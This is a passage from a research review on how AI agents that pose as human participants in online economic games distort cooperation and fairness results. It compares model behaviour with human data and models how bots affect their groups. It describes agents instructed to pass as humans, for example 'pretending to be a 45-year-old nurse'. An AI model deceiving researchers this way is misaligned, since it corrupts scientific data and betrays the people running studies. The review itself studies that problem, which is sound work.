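But these respondents were mostly human. Every respondent who reached the CAPTCHA in the 2020 survey passed it, and Kennedy and colleagues found at most a handful of possible bots. Their figures show how careless and dishonest people affect an experiment. An AI agent may read the text more closely than an honest participant does, so researchers can't assume that it will react weakly. It may be closer to the trolls that Ahler and colleagues worried about, who give joke answers and could push an effect in any direction, though the trolls in their own experiment only added noise.

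### How generous language models are

To predict the bias from AI agents, researchers need to know how language models play. They usually test this without human participants, by sending a model the rules of a game as text and repeating the request many times.

In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) collected 100 decisions per game from each of four models. GPT-4o gave away exactly $50 of $100 in every dictator game, which is more than people give on average. DeepSeek-V3 contributed exactly half of its points in every public goods game, also more than people did. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, gave more than people in the dictator game but contributed less than people in the public goods game. So bots running the same model can raise a study's average in one game and lower it in another.

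Models differ more in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the split, leaving both with nothing. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) gave ten models the instructions from an experiment in India in which people had offered 19% of the sum on average. GPT-5.1 offered 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 38%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 37% and GPT-4o 34%. Claude Opus 4.1 offered 20%, while Kimi K1.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro offered 6%, 4% and 2%. The original experimenters had written the instructions to encourage low offers, so the high offers are more surprising.

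*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the widest comparison, covering 25 models and 38 games. In cooperation games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time, GPT-5.4 48.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. Affonso cites human averages of about 37% cooperation in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and 37.7% contributions in public goods games. The gap between models was similarly wide in the trust game, in which one player sends money that the experimenter triples and the other decides how much to return. Affonso's index of trust runs from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5, and human senders transfer about half.

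Part of this gap may come from the design. The nine frontier models played only against scripted strategies, with one trial per combination of game and opponent. The 16 others, mostly cheaper models, also played against one another. A model that returns cooperation for cooperation will cooperate less against selfish opponents, so the percentages depend on the pairings as well as the models. But after an opponent had cooperated, GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 92.8% of the time, a difference too large for the choice of opponents to explain.

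Researchers can't tell from a model's maker or capability whether its next version will be generous. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of fifteen studies, offers some evidence that more capable models are more selfish. In one study, GPT-3.5 was fairer than people in the dictator game, and in another, models with stronger reasoning came closer to the selfish theoretical solution of the ultimatum game. But GPT-5.1 made the most generous offers of the ten models that Polachek and colleagues tested. Affonso found that cooperation fell between OpenAI models, from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, but rose between Google models, from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% with Gemini 3 Flash.

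Models also differ from people in how their play changes over time. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared eleven models with human data from a repeated public goods game. Eight models contributed about as much as people did in the first round, but none did in the last. Human contributions usually fall during the game, but seven models ended higher than they started, three ended where they began, and one declined. Testing a single decision can therefore make a model look more human than it is.

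### How varied their choices are

People who play the same game make very different choices, while some models make almost the same choice every time. Wang and colleagues measured this variation as the standard deviation of choices divided by the range of possible choices, averaged over several games. It was 0.231 for humans, 0.054 for GPT-4o and 0.030 for DeepSeek-V3. The two smaller models varied more, at 0.110 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.218 for Llama-3.1-8B.

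Agents that run on a model like GPT-4o would thus behave more like bots that always enter 10 than like bots that choose at random. They would reduce the variance of the data, making an estimate look more precise while making it less accurate. If different owners use different models, the bots' pooled choices will vary more. Owners may also give their agents invented identities. Wang and colleagues found that assigning a sex, age, education, ethnicity or occupation significantly changed the models' choices in 36% of their tests, but in only 12.5% of those on the public goods game.

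### How they react to stakes, wording and reputation

How much bots distort a result depends on what the researcher varies. Models often react weakly or oddly to changes in payoffs. In the Indian experiment, people offered a smaller share as the sum grew from 20 to 20,000 rupees. Polachek and colleagues tested models with the same sums plus one of 200,000 rupees, and only Gemini 1.5 Pro lowered its offers steadily. Telling a model that it already had 493 rupees tended to lower its offers, though only slightly for some models, whereas existing wealth had no significant effect on people. AI agents in such a study would weaken the real effect of the stakes and could create a false effect of wealth.

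Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, report a similar weakness in GPT-4o. It played prisoner's dilemmas, trust games and ultimatum games under six sets of payoffs each, and its choices hardly depended on the payoffs. They estimated its aversion to earning more than the other player at 0.67, against 0.24 for people. They call such models "nice but naïve". Telling the model to be purely self-interested changed its average behaviour modestly but did not make it respond to the payoffs.

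Newer models show the same pattern in at least one game. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested five models in a collective-risk dilemma, in which players contribute towards a shared target and may lose everything if they miss it. When the risk of loss is low, the target isn't worth reaching, so a group that wants to earn the most should contribute nothing. Four of the models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen3-235B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) contributed nearly equal amounts above and below the risk level at which the target becomes worth reaching. The paper notes that a very cautious player might also contribute at low risk, so this may not be a mistake. Either way, these models would dilute the measured effect in an experiment that varied the risk around that level.

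Wording can strongly affect how a language model plays a game, even when the payoffs stay the same. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, wrote 40 versions of each of seven games, changing the wording but not the incentives. For each model, they fitted a rule that predicted choices from the payoffs under some wordings, then compared its predictions for a new wording with those of a rule fitted directly to that wording. On their scale, 0 means that the first rule works as well as the second, and 1 is the worst possible result. The average was 0.05 for choices between lotteries, 0.46 for the public goods game, 0.48 for the ultimatum game and 0.53 for the dictator and trust games.

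Dong and colleagues tested only small or old models on the cooperation games: GPT-4.1-nano, Gemma-3-12B and two versions of Llama 3.1. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, was much steadier, but they ran it only on lotteries and two other games that don't involve sharing. Asking the four basic models to reason step by step made them a little steadier in the public goods game and less steady in the ultimatum game.

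In a different game, *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) found that the choice of model mattered more than the type of prompt. Two players take turns either to end the game or to pass and let it continue. At most of their turns, GPT-5.4-Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B ended the game almost every time, while GPT-5.1 always passed in one version. The large gap between models suggests that some tend to make the same choice whatever the prompt, and a model that always does the same thing has a treatment effect of zero. The gap doesn't rule out large wording effects within each model.

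Small details of the setup can also shift models' choices. When Wang and colleagues replaced a free numerical answer with a list of options, the models' choices changed significantly in 55% of the tests. Polachek and colleagues told their ten models at the start to respond as if they were human, and repeating that instruction just before the answer raised the ultimatum offers of seven of them. This matters because the owner of an agent is likely to tell it to pass as a person.

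Models react strongly to information about the other player. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 played a 20-round prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. The models cooperated in 61.9% of choices with partners described as cooperative and 41.5% with partners described as competitive. The partner's actual play had a larger effect, as the models cooperated in 91.2% of choices with a generous partner and 17.7% with an exploitative one.

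Reputation explained a much larger share of the variation in the models' choices than in those of people who had played the same game. This comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the models' choices vary less. But if bots do react more strongly than humans, they will inflate the measured effect. For example, if a good reputation raises cooperation by 10 percentage points among humans and by 20.4 points among bots, as it did for these three models, a sample with 20% bots will show an effect of 12.1 points.

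### Size and direction of the bias

Affonso's figures give a rough idea of how much bots could change a cooperation rate. The table shows the rate a researcher would observe if 37% of the humans cooperated and all the bots were of one kind.

| Bot share | Bots that play like GPT-5 Nano (1.5%) | Random bots (50%) | Bots that play like Claude Opus 4.6 (71.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 35.6% | 37.5% | 38.4% |
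| 20% | 29.9% | 39.6% | 43.9% |
| 40% | 22.8% | 42.2% | 50.8% |

These figures are illustrations, since the model rates come from repeated games and the human rate from one-shot games. They suggest that bots on Prolific distort an average only slightly. If bots make up 4% of the sample, even a model with an extreme cooperation rate shifts the average by about 1.4 points, which is less than the standard error of 2.4 points in a sample of 400 people. If they make up 40%, which is possible on MTurk, the error could reach 14 points in either direction, and a researcher who doesn't know the model can't tell which.

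The direction of the bias in a treatment effect is a little easier to guess. Agents will probably shrink the effects of changes in payoffs and may exaggerate the effects of reputation. The evidence doesn't support any prediction for changes in wording, which many cooperation experiments test, for example by calling the same game a community project or an investment. The usual defence that bad data only make a study more conservative is therefore weakest for these framing experiments.

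All of this evidence comes from models that received a block of text, whereas an agent reads a web page, follows its owner's instructions and may be pretending to be a 45-year-old nurse. The studies also lag behind current models because publication takes time. Dong and colleagues' paper from June 2026 tested GPT-4.1-nano, and an October paper by de Melo and colleagues tested nothing newer than GPT-5.2. The newest models in any of these studies are GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and none of the studies covers the strongest models available in December 2026. The delay matters because behaviour can change between versions, as it did when OpenAI's small models went from cooperating half the time to almost never.

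The delay may matter less for actual bots than for the state of the art. Someone who earns a dollar or two per study has a reason to use a cheap model, and Rilla and colleagues showed that some agents run entirely on a desktop computer. The small models in these tests could therefore be a better guide to the bots in a sample than the strongest models. Nobody has yet identified which models the agents in real studies use, so a researcher who wants to estimate $\mu_B$ or $\tau_B$ has to run several current models through the exact pages of the experiment and record their responses.

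## How one bot changes its group over repeated rounds

The formulas in the previous section assume that humans play the same way whether or not there are bots in the sample, which stops being true once players see results between rounds. If a bot gives nothing in round 1, its three group-mates see a small pot, earn less and may give less in round 2. This is called interference, where one participant's presence or behaviour changes another's outcome.

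Human players also influence one another's choices, and economists repeat cooperation games partly to study that influence. They usually account for it by treating the whole group as one observation. A bot adds influence that has nothing to do with human cooperation, and the researcher doesn't know which groups it affects.

### How many groups contain a bot

Suppose bots make up a fraction π of the participants and the software fills groups of *n* players at random. Each seat holds a human with probability 1 − π, so all *n* seats hold humans with probability $(1-\pi)^n$, and

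$$\text{share of groups with at least one bot} = 1-(1-\pi)^n.$$

For a human in a group of four, the chance of having at least one bot among the three group-mates is $1-(1-\pi)^3$.

| Bot share | Groups of four with at least one bot | Humans with at least one bot in their group |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 15.1% | 11.5% |
| 5% | 18.5% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 34.4% | 27.1% |
| 20% | 59.0% | 48.8% |
| 40% | 87.0% | 78.4% |

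Some researchers form new groups every round, which exposes more people to bots, but for fewer rounds each. If 5% of a large pool were bots, 79% of humans would meet at least one bot in ten rounds of a four-player game, most of them only once or twice.

The formula overstates the number of affected groups if bots arrive together. A waiting room groups participants who arrive at about the same time, so someone who starts several bots at once may fill most of a group with them.

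### Why contributions fall even without bots

Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, combined data from 237 public goods games played by 17,940 participants. On average, people contributed 49% of their points in the first round and 2.4 percentage points less in each round after that. Economists disagree about why contributions fall, and how people will react to a bot depends on the reason.

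One explanation is imperfect conditional cooperation, in which people follow what others give but fall a little short of it. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, tested this on 140 students in Zurich, using the four-player game with 20 points and a return of 0.4. Each student filled in a table showing how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three players, and these entries could count for money. By this measure, 55% were conditional cooperators, and 23% gave nothing whatever the others gave. The average student's entries followed the rule 0.956 + 0.425 × the others' average, so someone who expected the others to give 10 would give about 5.

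The same students also played ten rounds in groups that changed every round, and stated in each round what they expected the others to give. A student's new expectation was roughly 0.57 times the old one plus 0.42 times what the others had just given. In Fischbacher and Gächter's simulations of the game, contributions stayed level when players formed expectations this way and matched them exactly, but fell almost as they had in the experiment when players partly followed the students' own tables. Giving every simulated player the same average table changed little until the last rounds, so the decline doesn't depend on free riders.

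The rival explanation is payoff-based learning. According to Burton-Chellew and West, many players contribute because they misunderstand the game, and they give less once they notice that contributing costs them money. This is hard to notice when most of a player's earnings come from the others' contributions. Burton-Chellew and West measured the difficulty by the share of the possible variation in earnings that a player controls. With *n* players and a marginal per-capita return of *r*, it is

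$$\text{influence} = \frac{1-r}{(1-r)+r(n-1)},$$

which is 33% for four players and a return of 0.4. Contributions fell faster in games where players had more influence. In a separate experiment, players put coins into a "black box" without knowing that other people's choices affected what came out. With an influence of 43%, their inputs fell from 46% to 15% over 16 rounds. With an influence of 11% or 12%, they ended at just over 50%.

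### What people do when they play with computers

Contributing to a group of computers helps no other person, so researchers use such games to measure how much people contribute out of confusion. In Houser and Kurzban's *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (2002), 20 students played in groups of four, and 32 others knowingly played with three computers each. Students contributed 52.8% of their points in the human groups and 28.6% in the computer groups. Over ten rounds, contributions fell from 62% to 51% with humans and from 46% to 14% with computers. Houser and Kurzban concluded that confusion explained about half of the contributions and all of the decline, though they had only five human groups.

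In a much larger experiment, *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022), 845 people filled in Fischbacher and Gächter's table twice, once for human group-mates and once for computers that chose at random. Conditional cooperators made up 76% of participants when the group-mates were human and 69% when they were computers. Average contributions to computers were 89% as large as those to humans.

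Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, varied what 616 students saw after each round. Contributions fell from 49% to 18% over nine rounds when students saw only their own earnings, and from 47% to 29% when they saw only what the others gave. Seeing the others' contributions did not significantly speed up the decline compared with seeing no information. This is weaker evidence against conditional cooperation than it looks, because if people copy their group-mates, some groups should drift up and others down, with little change in the average. Of the groups that saw only contributions, 17% finished higher than they started.

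Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) disagree in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*. Their players, who had to answer comprehension questions correctly before starting, gave significantly more to humans than to computers. But Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that 74% of the players then failed a different comprehension question. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) add in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* that the players still gave substantial amounts to computers.

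But confusion doesn't explain all cooperation. In *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, telling players which strategies maximise their own and the group's income had no significant effect on contributions. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) found that simple learning can't produce the dynamics that economists attribute to conditional cooperators. In *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (Baader, Gächter and colleagues, 2022), students responded to another player's move in 64 prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs. About two thirds of the students placed a significantly positive value on the other player's earnings.

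Both processes are probably at work. For the bot problem, whether people follow their group-mates matters more than why, and the 845 participants followed computers almost as readily as humans. However, they filled in the table only once for each kind of group-mate, so their answers don't show whether people keep following a computer after seeing their own earnings for ten rounds.

A third possibility is that people tire of cooperating. Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026), in *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, tracked 1,589 groups of borrowers in Sierra Leone for up to five years. Repayment fell during each loan and rebounded when the next began. They attribute this pattern to fading motivation and effort rather than learning or strategic behaviour. Repaying a loan over months is very different from playing a half-hour game, but people who tire would give less over time even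 in a group with a generous bot.

### What the explanations predict when a bot joins

A bot that gives all 20 of its points in every round will lead the humans in its group to give more than usual if people follow the others' average. If they learn only from their earnings, its generosity won't change what they do. It adds 8 points to everyone's earnings in each round whatever they choose, so a player who gives less still earns more. But because the bot's contribution never changes, only two group-mates' contributions vary, which should make learning easier. Counting only those two, the influence formula gives 43% instead of 33%, and the humans' contributions should fall a little faster than normal.

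A bot that never gives anything makes the two explanations harder to tell apart, because contributions fall in either case. They should fall faster if people are following the bot. Experiments with planted bots, which the next section covers, can test these predictions.

The predictions also depend on whether the software shows players one another's earnings. A bot that gives nothing earns the most in every round and a bot that gives everything earns the least, so seeing either one's earnings makes it obvious that giving less pays more. Burton-Chellew and West found that contributions generally fell sooner or faster in games that displayed group-mates' earnings.

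There is some direct evidence on how learners respond to bots that answer at random. Burton-Chellew and West (2022), in *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, repeated the black-box experiment with random computer players in place of the hidden humans. The rate at which contributions declined did not differ significantly in any of three versions of the game. But these participants never saw what the others gave and didn't know that others were involved, so they could not base their own contributions on anyone else's.

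### A round-by-round model

The model below illustrates how far one bot can move a group if people follow their group-mates, but it is not an estimate. It assumes that groups of four stay together for ten rounds and that every human gives 10 points in round 1. In each later round, every human gives 90% of the other three members' average contribution in the previous round. In an all-human group, contributions therefore fall by 10% each round, from 10 points in round 1 to 3.9 in round 10.

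Now replace one human with a bot that gives *B* points in every round. Each remaining human sees two humans who gave *h* and one bot that gave *B*, so the next contribution is

$$h' = 0.9 \times \frac{2h+B}{3} = 0.6h + 0.3B.$$

| Humans' contribution in | All-human group | One bot giving 0 | One bot giving 10 | One bot giving 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Round 2 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 12.0 |
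| Round 3 | 8.1 | 3.6 | 8.4 | 13.2 |
| Round 5 | 6.6 | 1.3 | 7.8 | 14.4 |
| Round 10 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 7.5 | 14.9 |

The humans' contributions approach 0.75*B, where the formula's output equals its input. The gap shrinks by 40% each round, so most of the bot's effect has occurred by round 5. A bot that picks a random number between 0 and 20 has the same average effect as one that always gives 10.

The bot that always gives 10 starts at the same level as the humans, so in round 2 they give exactly what they would have given without it. It changes the group after that only because its own contributions don't fall. AI agents might well play this way, since only one of the eleven language models in the benchmark described earlier gave less at the end of the game than at the start. Other agents could resemble the bot that gives nothing. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*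 (2026), simulated players contributed almost nothing when instructed to maximise final earnings, and an agent's owner has an obvious reason to give the same instruction.

### From one group to the whole sample

Suppose that 10% of participants are bots that always give 10, and that the software assigns them to groups at random. In round 10, the model gives:

| Bots in the group | Share of groups | Average of the humans | Average of all four players |
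|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| One | 29.2% | 7.5 | 8.1 |
| Two | 4.9% | 8.6 | 9.3 |
| Three or four | 0.4% | 9.0 | 9.8 |

Weighting each group average by its share gives about 5.4 points across all players, compared with 3.9 without bots. Simple mixing, which ignores interference, predicts 4.5. The bots therefore raise the average by 1.5 points instead of 0.6, so in this example their effect on the other players in their groups makes the bias about 2.5 times as large.

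Deleting every bot from the data would remove only about a third of this error. The remaining humans average 4.9, because more than a quarter of them played with a bot.

The size of the bias depends on what the bots do. If they always give 0, the average in round 10 is 2.6 instead of the 3.5 expected from mixing alone, and the bias is 3.4 times as large as mixing would produce. If they always give 20, the average is 8.2 instead of 5.5, and the bias is 2.7 times as large.

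The figure of 0.9 is a rough choice between two estimates. Fischbacher and Gächter's regressions together imply that their students gave about 0.77 points for each point they expected from the others. Arechar and colleagues' online players gave slightly more than one point for each point in the others' average in the previous round. With 0.77, the model's bias is 2.2 times as large as mixing predicts.

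Other assumptions probably make the model overstate the effect. Real people revise their expectations gradually, some ignore their group-mates, and Baader and colleagues cite two studies in which conditional cooperation weakened with repetition. If people learned only from their earnings, bots would have almost no effect on their group-mates, and the error would be close to the 0.6 points that come from including bots' contributions in the average. With 10% bots that always give 10, the true error is probably between 0.6 and 1.5 points.

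### Decline, last rounds and treatments

Bots that always give 10 make cooperation look more durable than it is. When they make up 10% of participants in the example, the average contribution falls by 4.6 points over the ten rounds, compared with 6.1 points in all-human groups. A researcher comparing this sample with a laboratory sample could conclude that online players sustain cooperation better. If the bots always give 0 instead, the average falls from 9 to 2.6, so cooperation looks weaker and more fragile than it is.

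In many cooperation experiments, researchers also look for a drop in contributions in the last round. Some people contribute partly to encourage the others to keep giving, and that reason disappears when no rounds are left. A scripted bot that enters the same number every time won't reduce its contribution. If humans cut theirs by 4 points and 10% of players are such bots, the measured drop is 3.6 points. The bot's last-round contribution can't influence the others, because they have no further round in which to react. But a generous bot may have kept its group-mates' contributions high in earlier rounds, which leaves them further to fall.

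Interference does the most damage to treatments that work through the group, such as punishment. Suppose that, in the model, the threat of punishment makes people match the others fully, so that humans keep giving 10. The true effect in round 10 is then 6.1 points. If 10% of the players are bots that always give 0 and never react to punishment, the average is 6.6 with punishment and 2.6 without it, so the measured effect is about 4 points. That is a third smaller than the true effect, whereas mixing alone would shrink it by a tenth. The loss is about as large as the share of groups that contain a bot, because in this model one unresponsive player is enough to undo the treatment in its group. Real groups might do better than the model if the three humans keep cooperating, or the humans might waste their points on punishing the bot.

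Bots can also influence their group through messages when a treatment allows communication. *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* describes an experiment in which groups of five gave substantially more when they could write anonymous messages, which someone read aloud after each round. A scripted bot would probably write nothing useful, but an AI agent can write messages that encourage or discourage giving. Because only the treatment condition allows messages, bots could change one condition much more than the other, in either direction, even if both contain the same share of bots.

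### Standard errors

Because group-mates influence one another, their contributions tend to be similar, and four players in one group provide less information than four independent people. If the correlation between members of a group is ρ, the standard error of an average is larger by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

With groups of four and a correlation of 0.3 between members of the same group, standard errors are 1.38 times as large as they would be if players were independent, and 400 players provide as much information as about 210 independent ones. An analyst who ignores this correlation will overstate the certainty of the results.

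Bots can increase the correlation between members of the same group, because each bot pushes everyone in its group in the same direction. In the model, all-human groups are identical, but with 10% bots that always give 10 points, the group averages in round 10 have a standard deviation of 2.1 points.

The usual remedy is to analyse groups instead of individuals, or to calculate standard errors that allow for correlation within groups. Burton-Chellew and Guérin, for example, analysed the averages of their 154 groups instead of 616 players. When groups change every round, a single bot can affect a whole session, directly or through the people it has played with. Fischbacher and Gächter reshuffled their groups, so they treated their six sessions as the independent units. A researcher who expects bots has a reason to run many small sessions instead of a few large ones. These methods account for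 the extra variation that bots cause, but they do not remove the bias in the average.

Groups without bots can also settle into lasting patterns of low or high cooperation. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) reports this among people in 134 Honduran villages who played ten rounds in fixed groups of five. Unusually high or low giving by a group over ten rounds is therefore weak evidence that one of its members is a bot.

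## What happened when researchers put bots into groups on purpose

The model in the previous section predicts that one bot can pull three people most of the way towards its own contribution if people follow their group-mates. Researchers can test this by planting bots in groups and comparing people who played with different bots, or with none.

### Hidden bots with a fixed strategy

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, ran an experiment very close to the one in the model. The final sample of 236 people, recruited on Prolific, played a ten-round public goods game with 100 tokens per round and a pot that grew by a factor of 1.5. Each group had three people and one bot. Depending on the condition, the bot gave all its tokens in every round, gave nothing, or matched the group's average contribution in the previous round. About half of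 the participants read that the fourth player was human, and the others read that it was an AI. After each round, players saw the group's total and their own earnings, but not who had given what.

The bot's strategy made almost no difference to how much people gave. In every condition, people gave about 40 to 50 tokens at the start and 30 to 40 at the end. In a regression, contributions were 1.1 tokens higher with a bot that gave nothing than with one that gave everything (95% confidence interval −4.5 to 6.7). The regression controls for what the others gave in the previous round, which could hide some of the bot's influence, but the raw averages for the three strategies also largely overlapped.

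The model failed here because people responded only weakly to their group. Each extra token the others gave in the previous round was associated with 0.14 extra tokens from a player, whereas the model assumes 0.9. Each extra token the player had given in the previous round was associated with 0.28 extra tokens. If people respond to a bot's tokens in the same way, replacing a bot that gives nothing with one that gives everything would eventually raise each person's contribution by about 7% of the endowment, compared with 74% in the model.

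The experiment could easily have missed an effect of 7%. The 236 people came from about 80 groups, roughly 27 per strategy. The regression accounts for repeated decisions by the same person but not for similarity between people in the same group, so its confidence intervals are probably too narrow. The result is strong evidence against an effect as large as the model's, but not against a modest one.

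Calling the bot an AI made no detectable difference either. People gave 0.4 tokens less on average when the label said AI, with a 90% confidence interval from 3.75 less to 2.95 more. Mutzner and colleagues had predicted lower contributions in these groups. They conclude that any effect of the label is smaller than 5 tokens in either direction, although they didn't preregister that threshold and the calculation again ignores groups. Excluding the roughly 19% of participants who doubted what they had read about their group did not change the conclusion. They think the label didn't matter because people saw only a total and couldn't tell what the AI had done. They don't claim the result would hold if individual contributions were visible.

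People did respond to bots in an earlier experiment that showed them individual contributions. Suri and Watts (2010), in *Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments*, ran ten-round games on MTurk with 24 players arranged in a network. Each player shared a pot with five neighbours and saw how much each one gave. In 30 of the games, four of the players were bots that gave either all 10 of their points every round or nothing every round, and they were placed so that nearly every human had exactly one bot as a neighbour. Suri and Watts did not tell players about the bots. They note that experimental economists object to such deception in principle, which probably helps explain why there are few experiments of this kind.

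The generous bots raised the contributions of the 20 humans, and the bots that gave nothing lowered them. In four of the five network shapes Suri and Watts tried, the humans' extra contributions added up to more than the generous bots' extra points. In those four, the average over all 24 seats therefore rose more than twice as far as simple mixing predicts, which fits the model well. But Suri and Watts ran only two to four games with generous bots for each network shape. All the players came from a panel of 152 people, some of whom played as many as 40 games, so they weren't typical participants.

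Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, found no such effect when they gave people a similar amount of contact with bots. Across the whole study, 1,024 MTurk workers played for 30 rounds in 64 networks of 16 people. Each person started with about 4.4 human neighbours on average and, in most conditions, one bot. In every round, players either kept their money or paid 5 cents per neighbour to give each one 10 cents. They then saw what each neighbour had chosen.

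In the eight networks without bots, the share of people who cooperated fell from 65.1% to 36.4%. It fell in much the same way in eight networks where the bots always cooperated and in eight where they played tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying their human neighbour's previous choice.

In both experiments the bots were hidden, players could see individual choices, and roughly one neighbour in five was a bot. Suri and Watts's players chose any amount from 0 to 10 and kept the same neighbours for ten rounds, while Shirado and Christakis's players made a yes-or-no choice and sometimes got the chance to change neighbours. Suri and Watts compared average contributions, but Shirado and Christakis mainly tested whether cooperation changed at a different rate over the rounds. A bot that raised cooperation by the same amount in every round would show up clearly in a comparison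 of averages but hardly at all in a test of the rate of change.

### Bots that change who plays with whom

Shirado and Christakis's bots had a large effect once they could influence the links between people. In every condition, the software picked 5% of the possible pairs of people in each round and let one person in each pair make or break the link. In three conditions, the bots cooperated in every round and offered their human neighbours extra chances to change links with other people. These three conditions differed only in which links the bots offered to change.

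| What the bots offered | People cooperating in the first round | People cooperating in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| To make or break a link with a random person | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| To make a link with someone who had just cooperated | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| To break a link with someone who had just defected | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Offers to break links with defectors worked best because they let cooperators gather in clusters, where they eventually earned more than the defectors. Offers to link with cooperators backfired because the bots made them to everyone, so defectors could attach themselves to people who were giving money away. Each row covers only eight networks, and starting rates differed by almost ten percentage points by chance. But the gap of almost 48 points between the last two rows is far too large to dismiss for those reasons.

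Cooperation was also significantly higher than in the networks without bots when Shirado and Christakis added just one bot to each of eight more networks. The bot had five links, about as many as an average person. It left neighbours who defected and looked for cooperators. It then offered its cooperating neighbours the chance to cut their links with defectors or, if they had no defecting neighbours, to meet another cooperator. By the later rounds the bot spent more than half of its moves introducing cooperators to one another, a tactic that had failed when bots used it on everybody from the start.

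We can learn little from this result about undeclared bots in ordinary public goods games, where no player can change who is in the group. Even in a game where players choose their partners, a bot participant would normally control only its own links. The planted bots could offer links between other people because the researchers' software allowed it. The more relevant finding is that bots which only cooperated or copied did not stop the decline.

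### When people gain by doing the opposite

The planted bots described so far all followed simple rules. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, used a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, to make the decisions. In their game, which doesn't involve generosity, 20 players choose between two roads in each of 40 rounds. A road takes 20 minutes plus 80 minutes multiplied by the share of players on it, so the trip takes everyone 60 minutes if they split evenly and 100 if they all pick the same road.

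Before each choice, players saw a message that named the road with less traffic in the previous round and warned that many others might switch to it. In groups made up entirely of AI agents, the warning kept almost all of the agents on the crowded road, round after round. Twelve groups of people, half of whom saw this message, split almost evenly between the two roads.

In September 2026, Ezaki and colleagues put 240 people from Prolific into 24 rooms with AI agents. Eight rooms had 5 agents, eight had 10 and eight had 15. The participants knew that some players were AIs, but not how many or which ones.

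| AI agents among the 20 players | People choosing the road that had been less crowded | People's average trip (minutes) | Agents' average trip (minutes) | Average trip of all players (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 61.8 | – | 61.8 |
| 5 | 65% | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 83% | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 91% | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 |

With 10 agents, the average trip was almost the same as in the all-human rooms, although the people behaved very differently. They had learned to take the road the agents avoided, which nearly balanced the traffic. A researcher who looked only at the room's average would have had no reason to suspect that half of the players were programs.

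Emptier roads are faster in this game, so people move to the road the bots leave emptier, which hides the bots' effect on the average. In a cooperation experiment, conditional cooperation enlarges that effect, so the road game is a poor guide to the size or direction of the bias. The game does show that people can adapt to AI agents within a few dozen rounds without knowing which players are agents. In rooms with 15 agents, the share of people who took the emptier road rose from 62% in rounds 2 to 5 to 95% in rounds 31 to 40.

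Ezaki and colleagues caution that the agents may not be the only cause of the differences between rooms. Rooms that needed more people filled first, so the number of agents was related to the order in which participants arrived. The team also authorised some replacement rooms after seeing early results, and the all-human rooms had run about two weeks earlier. Traffic became more uneven as the number of agents rose in all eight sets of rooms, which gives a p-value of 0.0039 if the sets are independent. If sets that shared a recruitment period count as one, too few remain for the p-value to fall below 0.0625, or below 0.25 under a stricter grouping.

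### Effects that outlast the game

Many studies use several games in one session, so a bot in the first game might affect how people play the second. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, tested this with 4,171 people from Prolific in two preregistered experiments. Participants played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a computer program. Half knew it was a program, and the other half believed it was another participant. The program always cooperated, always defected, chose at random or played tit for tat. Then everyone played ten rounds with a new partner, a real person.

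Harrell and Traeger report their results as odds ratios, which the table converts to percentages to make them easier to read. It shows how the first game changes a person's chance of cooperating with the new partner near the start of the second game, if that chance would otherwise be 50%.

| First partner | Experiment 1 (2,053 people) | Experiment 2 (2,118 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Described as a bot instead of a person | 32% | 43% |
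| Played tit for tat instead of choosing at random | 76% | 66% |
| Always cooperated instead of choosing at random | 65% | 62% |

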